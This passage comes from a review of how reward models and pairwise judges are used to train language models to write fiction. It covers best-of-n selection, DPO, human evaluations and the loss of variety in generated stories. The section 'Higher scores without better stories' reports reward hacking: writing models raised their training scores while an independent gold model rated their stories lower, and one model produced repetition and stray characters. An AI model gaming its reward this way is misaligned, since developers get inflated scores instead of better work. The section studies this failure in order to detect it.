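Here m(n) is the expected maximum of n draws from a standard normal distribution, which is 0.56 for two drafts, 1.77 for 16 and 1.87 for 20. Under the same assumptions, pairwise accuracy on two random drafts is 1/2 + arcsin(ρ)/π. A reward model with 60% accuracy therefore has a ρ of 0.31 and gains about 0.55 standard deviations from 16 drafts. A perfect judge would gain roughly as much from two. With 75% accuracy, the gain from 16 drafts would be 1.25 standard deviations. This formula uses accuracy on drafts by one model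 for one prompt, which a benchmark that mixes human and AI writing may overstate.

The best evidence that expert readers notice the difference comes from WQRM, the reward model trained on professional edits. Chakrabarty and colleagues fine-tuned language models to revise a draft by listing the weak phrases, rewriting each one, and putting the new wording into the text. Nine professional writers then ranked three texts: the first draft, a random revision, and the revision that WQRM scored highest out of 20. The highest-scoring revision had a mean rank of 1.58, which implies that it won about 71% of its comparisons, while the random revision won about 45% and the first draft 37%.

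Revision alone therefore helped only a little, and choosing the right revision helped much more. The true effect of selection may be even larger, because the researchers used WQRM to discard revisions that scored below the first draft before they picked the random one.

The writers' agreement with WQRM was 66% overall and 72.2% when the scores differed by more than one point, but it was close to chance when the gap was very small. Someone using WQRM could reasonably treat texts with nearly equal scores as equally good and choose between them on other grounds.

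Xia and colleagues also had StoryReward choose from sets of 16 stories, but they compared its choices only with those of other reward models. Those comparisons show which reward model to use, but not how much better the chosen story is than a single draft. The average human rank of the chosen stories would show that, since a random choice would rank 8.5 out of 16 on average.

A model can also select among its own drafts. In *Rubric Curriculum RL* (Motwani, Krishnan and colleagues, 2026), two small Qwen3 models compared every pair of their own stories and kept the one with the most wins. OpenAI's GPT-5.2, as judge, preferred the selected stories to single drafts even when there were only two drafts to choose from. The advantage grew with the number of drafts and was larger for the 8-billion-parameter model than for the 4-billion-parameter one.

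### From selection to training

Motwani and colleagues also show how selection relates to training. For two drafts, the expected gain in quality from letting a judge choose is:

gain = μ × ν

The first factor, μ, is the average difference in quality between two drafts. The second, ν, is the judge's accuracy minus 50%, with more weight on pairs that differ more in quality. If drafts differ by 10 points out of 100 and the judge picks the better one 70% of the time, selection raises average quality by 10 × 0.2, or 2 points.

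The same product appears in reinforcement learning. Suppose each draft's reward is the probability that the judge prefers it to another draft by the current model. A small, idealised training step of size η then changes the average quality of the model's drafts by approximately ημν/2. Training therefore stops helping when the drafts are all equally good (μ = 0) or when the judge's preferences are unrelated to quality (ν = 0). If the judge tends to prefer the worse drafts, ν is negative and training makes the writing worse.

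A judge's ν can start high and fall during training. If the judge is fixed while the drafts change, its accuracy on the original texts may be a poor guide to its accuracy on later drafts.

### When the more accurate judge gives the worse result

*Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* tests this with fiction. Raychev and colleagues used their 32-billion-parameter model, which matches Reddit votes on 79% of LitBench pairs, as a stand-in for human readers. This "gold model" labelled about 21,800 pairs of human-written stories, and the researchers trained smaller judges, with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, on those labels.

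Half of the judges learned from labelled examples to output only the letter of the better story. The others wrote out their reasoning first and were trained by reinforcement learning to give correct verdicts. On held-out pairs of human stories, the reasoning judges agreed with the gold model more often at every size.

The researchers then used each judge to train a separate writing model with online direct preference optimisation (DPO):

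1. The writing model writes two stories for a prompt.
2. The judge compares them in both orders, and the training program drops the pair if the verdicts conflict.
3. An update makes the preferred story more probable relative to the other one.
4. The updated model writes new stories, and the process repeats.

The loss for each pair is:

loss = −log σ(β[log(π(y⁺)/π_ref(y⁺)) − log(π(y⁻)/π_ref(y⁻))])

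Here y⁺ is the preferred story, y⁻ is the other one, π is the writing model and π_ref is a frozen copy of it from before training. The loss is the Bradley–Terry loss with β log(π/π_ref) in place of a reward model's score. A larger β keeps the writing model closer to π_ref.

During training, the gold model compared stories from different stages and runs, and the researchers converted the results into Elo ratings. On this scale, a lead of 400 points means odds of 10 to 1. The table shows how far the best version trained with a letter-only judge led the best version trained with a reasoning judge. The last column converts each lead into the share of comparisons that the letter-only version should win.

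| Writing model | Judge | Lead in Elo points (95% interval) | Implied wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6B | 4B | −35 (−134 to 49) | 45% |
| 1.7B | 4B | 113 (43 to 176) | 66% |
| 4B | 0.6B | 41 (−32 to 104) | 56% |
| 4B | 1.7B | 145 (104 to 239) | 70% |
| 4B | 4B | 135 (49 to 241) | 69% |
| 4B | 8B | 41 (−67 to 143) | 56% |
| 4B | 14B | 269 (128 to 488) | 82% |
| 8B | 4B | 302 (158 to 573) | 85% |

The less accurate judges led to better stories, as scored by the gold model, in seven of the eight settings, and the lead was clear in five. An earlier, less accurate version of one reasoning judge was also better for training a writing model than a later version. The judge agreed with the gold model on 79.2% of pairs after 250 training steps and 82.3% after 300.

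Raychev and colleagues don't know why. The reasoning judges may have learned arguments that work for Reddit stories but not for the stories a model writes after hundreds of updates. Two equally accurate judges can also be wrong about different pairs, and some mistakes change the writing model's weights more than others.

No person read any of these stories, which is the experiment's main weakness. The gold model and the more successful judges output only a letter, and all the models belong to the Qwen3 family, so those judges may have done well because they share the gold model's preferences. The gold model had also learned only from human-written stories, so its 79% accuracy may not apply to AI stories.

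A small check with another judge suggests that the gold model overstates the difference. The much larger Qwen3-235B compared the best stories from two of the settings, which used a 4-billion-parameter writing model with judges of 4 and 14 billion parameters. Based on the gold ratings, the letter-only versions should have won about 76% of these comparisons, but they won 42 of 80, or 52.5%. The 95% interval, 42% to 63%, includes 50%, so the letter-only versions may not have been better by this judge's standards.

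The experiment gives stronger evidence about benchmarks than about reasoning. The gold model supplied both the labels for the accuracy test and the ratings after training, yet the two rankings usually differed. Malik and colleagues likewise found that, above a fairly low threshold, higher benchmark scores brought almost no gain in training. Developers choosing a reward for training should therefore train a model with each candidate and have people compare the resulting stories.

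### Training results that people judged

In *Rewarding Creativity*, a paper from Alibaba, a language model continues a story from character profiles, a summary of earlier events and an outline of what should happen next. The paper's generative reward model learned from more than 4,000 pairs labelled by professional screenwriters, and from pairs on which several language models agreed. On a separate set of 500 pairs, it agreed with screenwriters 68.3% of the time, compared with 62.0% for Claude 4 Sonnet and 54.1% for a scalar reward model.

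*Rewarding Creativity* turns pairwise verdicts into rewards by following a method from *Writing-Zero*. The language model writes a group of continuations, and the program picks one at random as a reference. Each of the others gets +1 if the reward model prefers it to the reference and −1 if not. Because the reference always comes from the current model, the standard rises as the model improves, and nobody has to supply an ideal answer.

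Human annotators then compared stories for 300 new prompts:

| Trained model compared with | Won | Tied | Lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| The same model before reinforcement learning | 72.4% | 10.1% | 17.5% |
| A model trained with the scalar reward model | 66.8% | 12.3% | 20.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 59.1% | 15.5% | 25.4% |

The first row is the best evidence that the reward improved the stories, because the two versions differ only in reinforcement learning. The win over Gemini could also come from the 72-billion-parameter model's other training, on about 30 billion tokens of story-related text and about 5,000 excerpts from published novels. The second row shows the value of a more accurate reward, but it isn't a fair test of scalar models in general, because the one tested here was barely better than guessing on the screenwriters' pairs. Another scalar model reached 78% on LitBench.

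Motwani and colleagues used no human labels. Their reward comes from a frozen copy of Qwen3-4B, the model they were training. For each prompt, the model writes eight stories, and the frozen copy compares every pair on one criterion at a time, such as plot or character development. A story's reward is the share of its comparisons it wins. Training starts with one criterion and adds another every 100 steps. The newest criterion gets half the weight, and the older ones split the rest equally.

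Three professional annotators each compared 500 pairs of stories, one from the trained model and one from the original. They preferred the trained model's stories 70.5% of the time, and all three agreed on 70.8% of comparisons. The preference was smallest for coherence (61.5%) and somewhat larger for creativity (66.5%). A small model can therefore improve its fiction considerably using only its own judgements and a written list of criteria.

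The human test doesn't show which part of the method was responsible. GPT-5.2 preferred the full method's stories to the original model's 73.9% of the time on one benchmark, compared with 69.6% when training used all the criteria from the start. The figure fell to 55.7% when training used absolute scores instead of pairwise comparisons. Comparing drafts directly seems to matter more than introducing the criteria gradually, at least to this judge. Each evaluation used only 40 pairs of stories, so the gap of about four points between the first two figures could easily be chance.

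Readers can prefer a trained model's stories even when those stories keep familiar AI habits. In a published example about a diplomat visiting a distant colony, the trained model says what something is not and then what it is at least eight times in about 1,000 words, as in "Understanding is not a bridge. It is a mirror." The original model's version does this about five times. One pair of stories can't show whether training makes the habit worse, but training clearly didn't remove it.

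Wei and colleagues also had a reward model compare drafts by the same model, but they added strict rules about form. A draft gets +2 for winning its comparison and −2 for losing. It loses 5 points if it is long and has no written plan, or short and has one, and up to 5 more if it is the wrong length. A long story without a plan therefore scores −3 even if it wins, which is worse than a planned story that loses. Their 8-billion-parameter model rose from 77.1 to 82.4 out of 100 on WritingBench, a collection of writing tasks, as scored by another language model. Some of the gain may come from better planning and more suitable lengths.

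The source of the reward and the judge of the results differ between these experiments:

| Experiment | Source of the reward | Judge of the results |
|---|---|---|
| *Rewarding Creativity* | Screenwriters' labels and language models' votes | Human annotators |
| Motwani and colleagues | A frozen copy of the model | Professional annotators and LLM judges |
| Raychev and colleagues | Judges trained on the gold model's labels | The gold model |
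| Wei and colleagues | A reward model trained on LitBench and greetings | A language model trained as a critic |

The human comparisons are stronger evidence, because a language model judging the results may share a bias with the one that supplied the reward. Results can also vary with which language model judges the stories. On another benchmark, Motwani and colleagues' trained model won 69.3% of comparisons judged by GPT-5.2 and 59.2% of those judged by Claude 4.5 Opus. When Claude graded stories against a rubric instead, the trained model scored 40.0, slightly below the original model's 40.8.

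### Higher scores without better stories

Reward hacking is easiest to see when a score and an independent measure move in opposite directions. In one of Raychev and colleagues' runs, a reasoning judge's rating of the writing model rose from 1,808 to 1,972 between steps 320 and 460, while the gold model's rating fell from 803 to 501. The two scales are separate, so only the directions of the changes can be compared. The gold ratings are noisy, since another model's rating rose by 128 points in ten steps, but a fall of about 300 points is probably too large to be noise alone.

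Across all eight settings, models trained with reasoning judges lost an average of 130 points between their peak and the end of training, compared with 60 for models trained with letter-only judges. Stopping earlier would have avoided most of these losses, but developers would need some measure other than the training reward to decide when to stop.

A model can also exploit a fixed rubric. When Motwani and colleagues trained a model on absolute scores from a full rubric, its scores climbed almost to the maximum, but GPT-5.2's preference for its stories levelled off after a few hundred steps. The stories repeated more phrases than the original model's, and some contained stray characters. In one, a reporter had covered small-town oddities for "_+#", where a length of time should be.

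Training a model on even a sensible criterion for too long can make its writing worse. The researchers trained several models on one criterion each. The stories kept improving on that criterion, but their overall quality peaked after about 100 steps and then declined. A model trained only on plot, for example, might add more and more events while neglecting the rest of the story. The full method therefore adds a new criterion after about 100 steps.

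The usual protection, a stronger penalty for moving away from the starting model, didn't help in Raychev and colleagues' experiment. They tried five penalty weights (β) from 0.1 down to 0.002, and the weakest gave the highest gold rating, 1,122 compared with about 378 for the strongest. A strong penalty limits improvement as well as exploitation, and these runs may have been too short for exploitation to outweigh the gains. The gold model might also have missed some of the damage, because it compares only two stories at a time and can't detect repetition across many.

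### Stories that become alike

Repetition across stories was severe in at least one run. When a 4-billion-parameter letter-only judge trained a writing model of the same size, 94% of the stories at the model's highest gold rating had the same opening line. Each story may have been good on its own, but a user who asked for ten would notice the repetition.

Training can nearly eliminate stories that many readers prefer, even if the reward perfectly reflects what readers like. If training reached the optimal policy, it would multiply the odds of the model writing one story rather than another by exp(difference in reward/β), where β sets the penalty for moving away from the original model. Suppose 55% of readers prefer story A to story B. The Bradley–Terry difference in reward is log(0.55/0.45), or 0.20. Full training would multiply the odds of A over B by about 7 with a β of 0.1, and by more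 than 20,000 with a β of 0.02, the usual value in Raychev and colleagues' experiment. At the lower β, the model would almost never write B, the story that 45% of readers prefer.

Actual training normally stops long before that point, but it moves in the same direction. Typicality bias, the proposed tendency of raters to favour familiar text, would make the stories even less varied. A judge that slightly prefers one kind of opening would have the same effect, because over thousands of updates the model can learn to use that opening habitually.

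Other studies find a similar narrowing. Raychev and colleagues cite a 2025 paper by Chung and colleagues as evidence that optimising for preference can reduce stylistic diversity. *Narrative Flattening* (2026) follows one model family's fiction through four stages: the base model, training on examples, DPO, and reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers. It reports that this training reduces variation in theme, emotion and style. The last stage doesn't reward writing, so a writing reward isn't the only possible cause of uniform fiction.

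*Evaluating the Diversity and Quality of LLM Generated Content* (2025) found that training on preferences made vocabulary and sentence structure more varied in creative writing but less varied in computer code. The result for creative writing could be consistent with findings that such training reduces variety, because a model can use a wider range of words while writing the same few plots. Researchers therefore need to measure variety in plots, openings and characters separately from variety in wording.

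### Ways to keep stories varied

One remedy is to change which stories count as winners. *Diverse Preference Optimization* (Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues, 2025) measures how unusual each response to a prompt is within a pool of responses, then pairs a rare, high-quality response as the winner with a common, low-quality one as the loser. If most of the drafts are set in a lighthouse and two are set in a laundrette, a good laundrette story would win against a weak lighthouse story. Training on these pairs pushes the model toward unusual responses that are also good.

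This method increased story diversity by 74.6% while keeping win rates similar to those of standard training. The increase is relative, so it doesn't show whether the stories became as varied as those by different human writers. The method also depends on how it measures rarity. If it counts only unusual words, the model could learn to tell the same lighthouse story in rarer words.

*CreativeInstruct* (Sahu, Bansal and Stengel-Eskin, 2026) tries to recover some of the base model's variety that later training removes. It teaches a model to insert a special marker into its text, which makes the passage after the marker more like the base model's writing. Human annotators rated the results more creative than the ordinary trained model's in 70.3% of cases. Sahu and colleagues also report that the stories were at least as diverse as those from methods that combine several models, with no loss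 of quality.

A third approach changes the model before reinforcement learning. *Improving Diversity in LLM Short Story Generation* (2026) first further trains a base model on a varied collection of creative writing. It then applies part of the weight change that teaches the model to follow instructions, scaled to restore that ability without losing the new variety. Starting with a more varied model should help because reinforcement learning can only reward stories that the model writes.

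Motwani and colleagues' changing criteria may also preserve variety. The researchers measured the model's entropy, which is higher when it spreads probability over more possible next words. Trained with their method, the model kept 93% of its original entropy, compared with 73% for training on a fixed rubric, and its stories repeated fewer phrases than the original model's. But entropy measures uncertainty about the next word, and a model can vary its words while keeping the same plot. A more direct test would be to show readers ten stories by each model on the same prompt and ask which set they would rather read.
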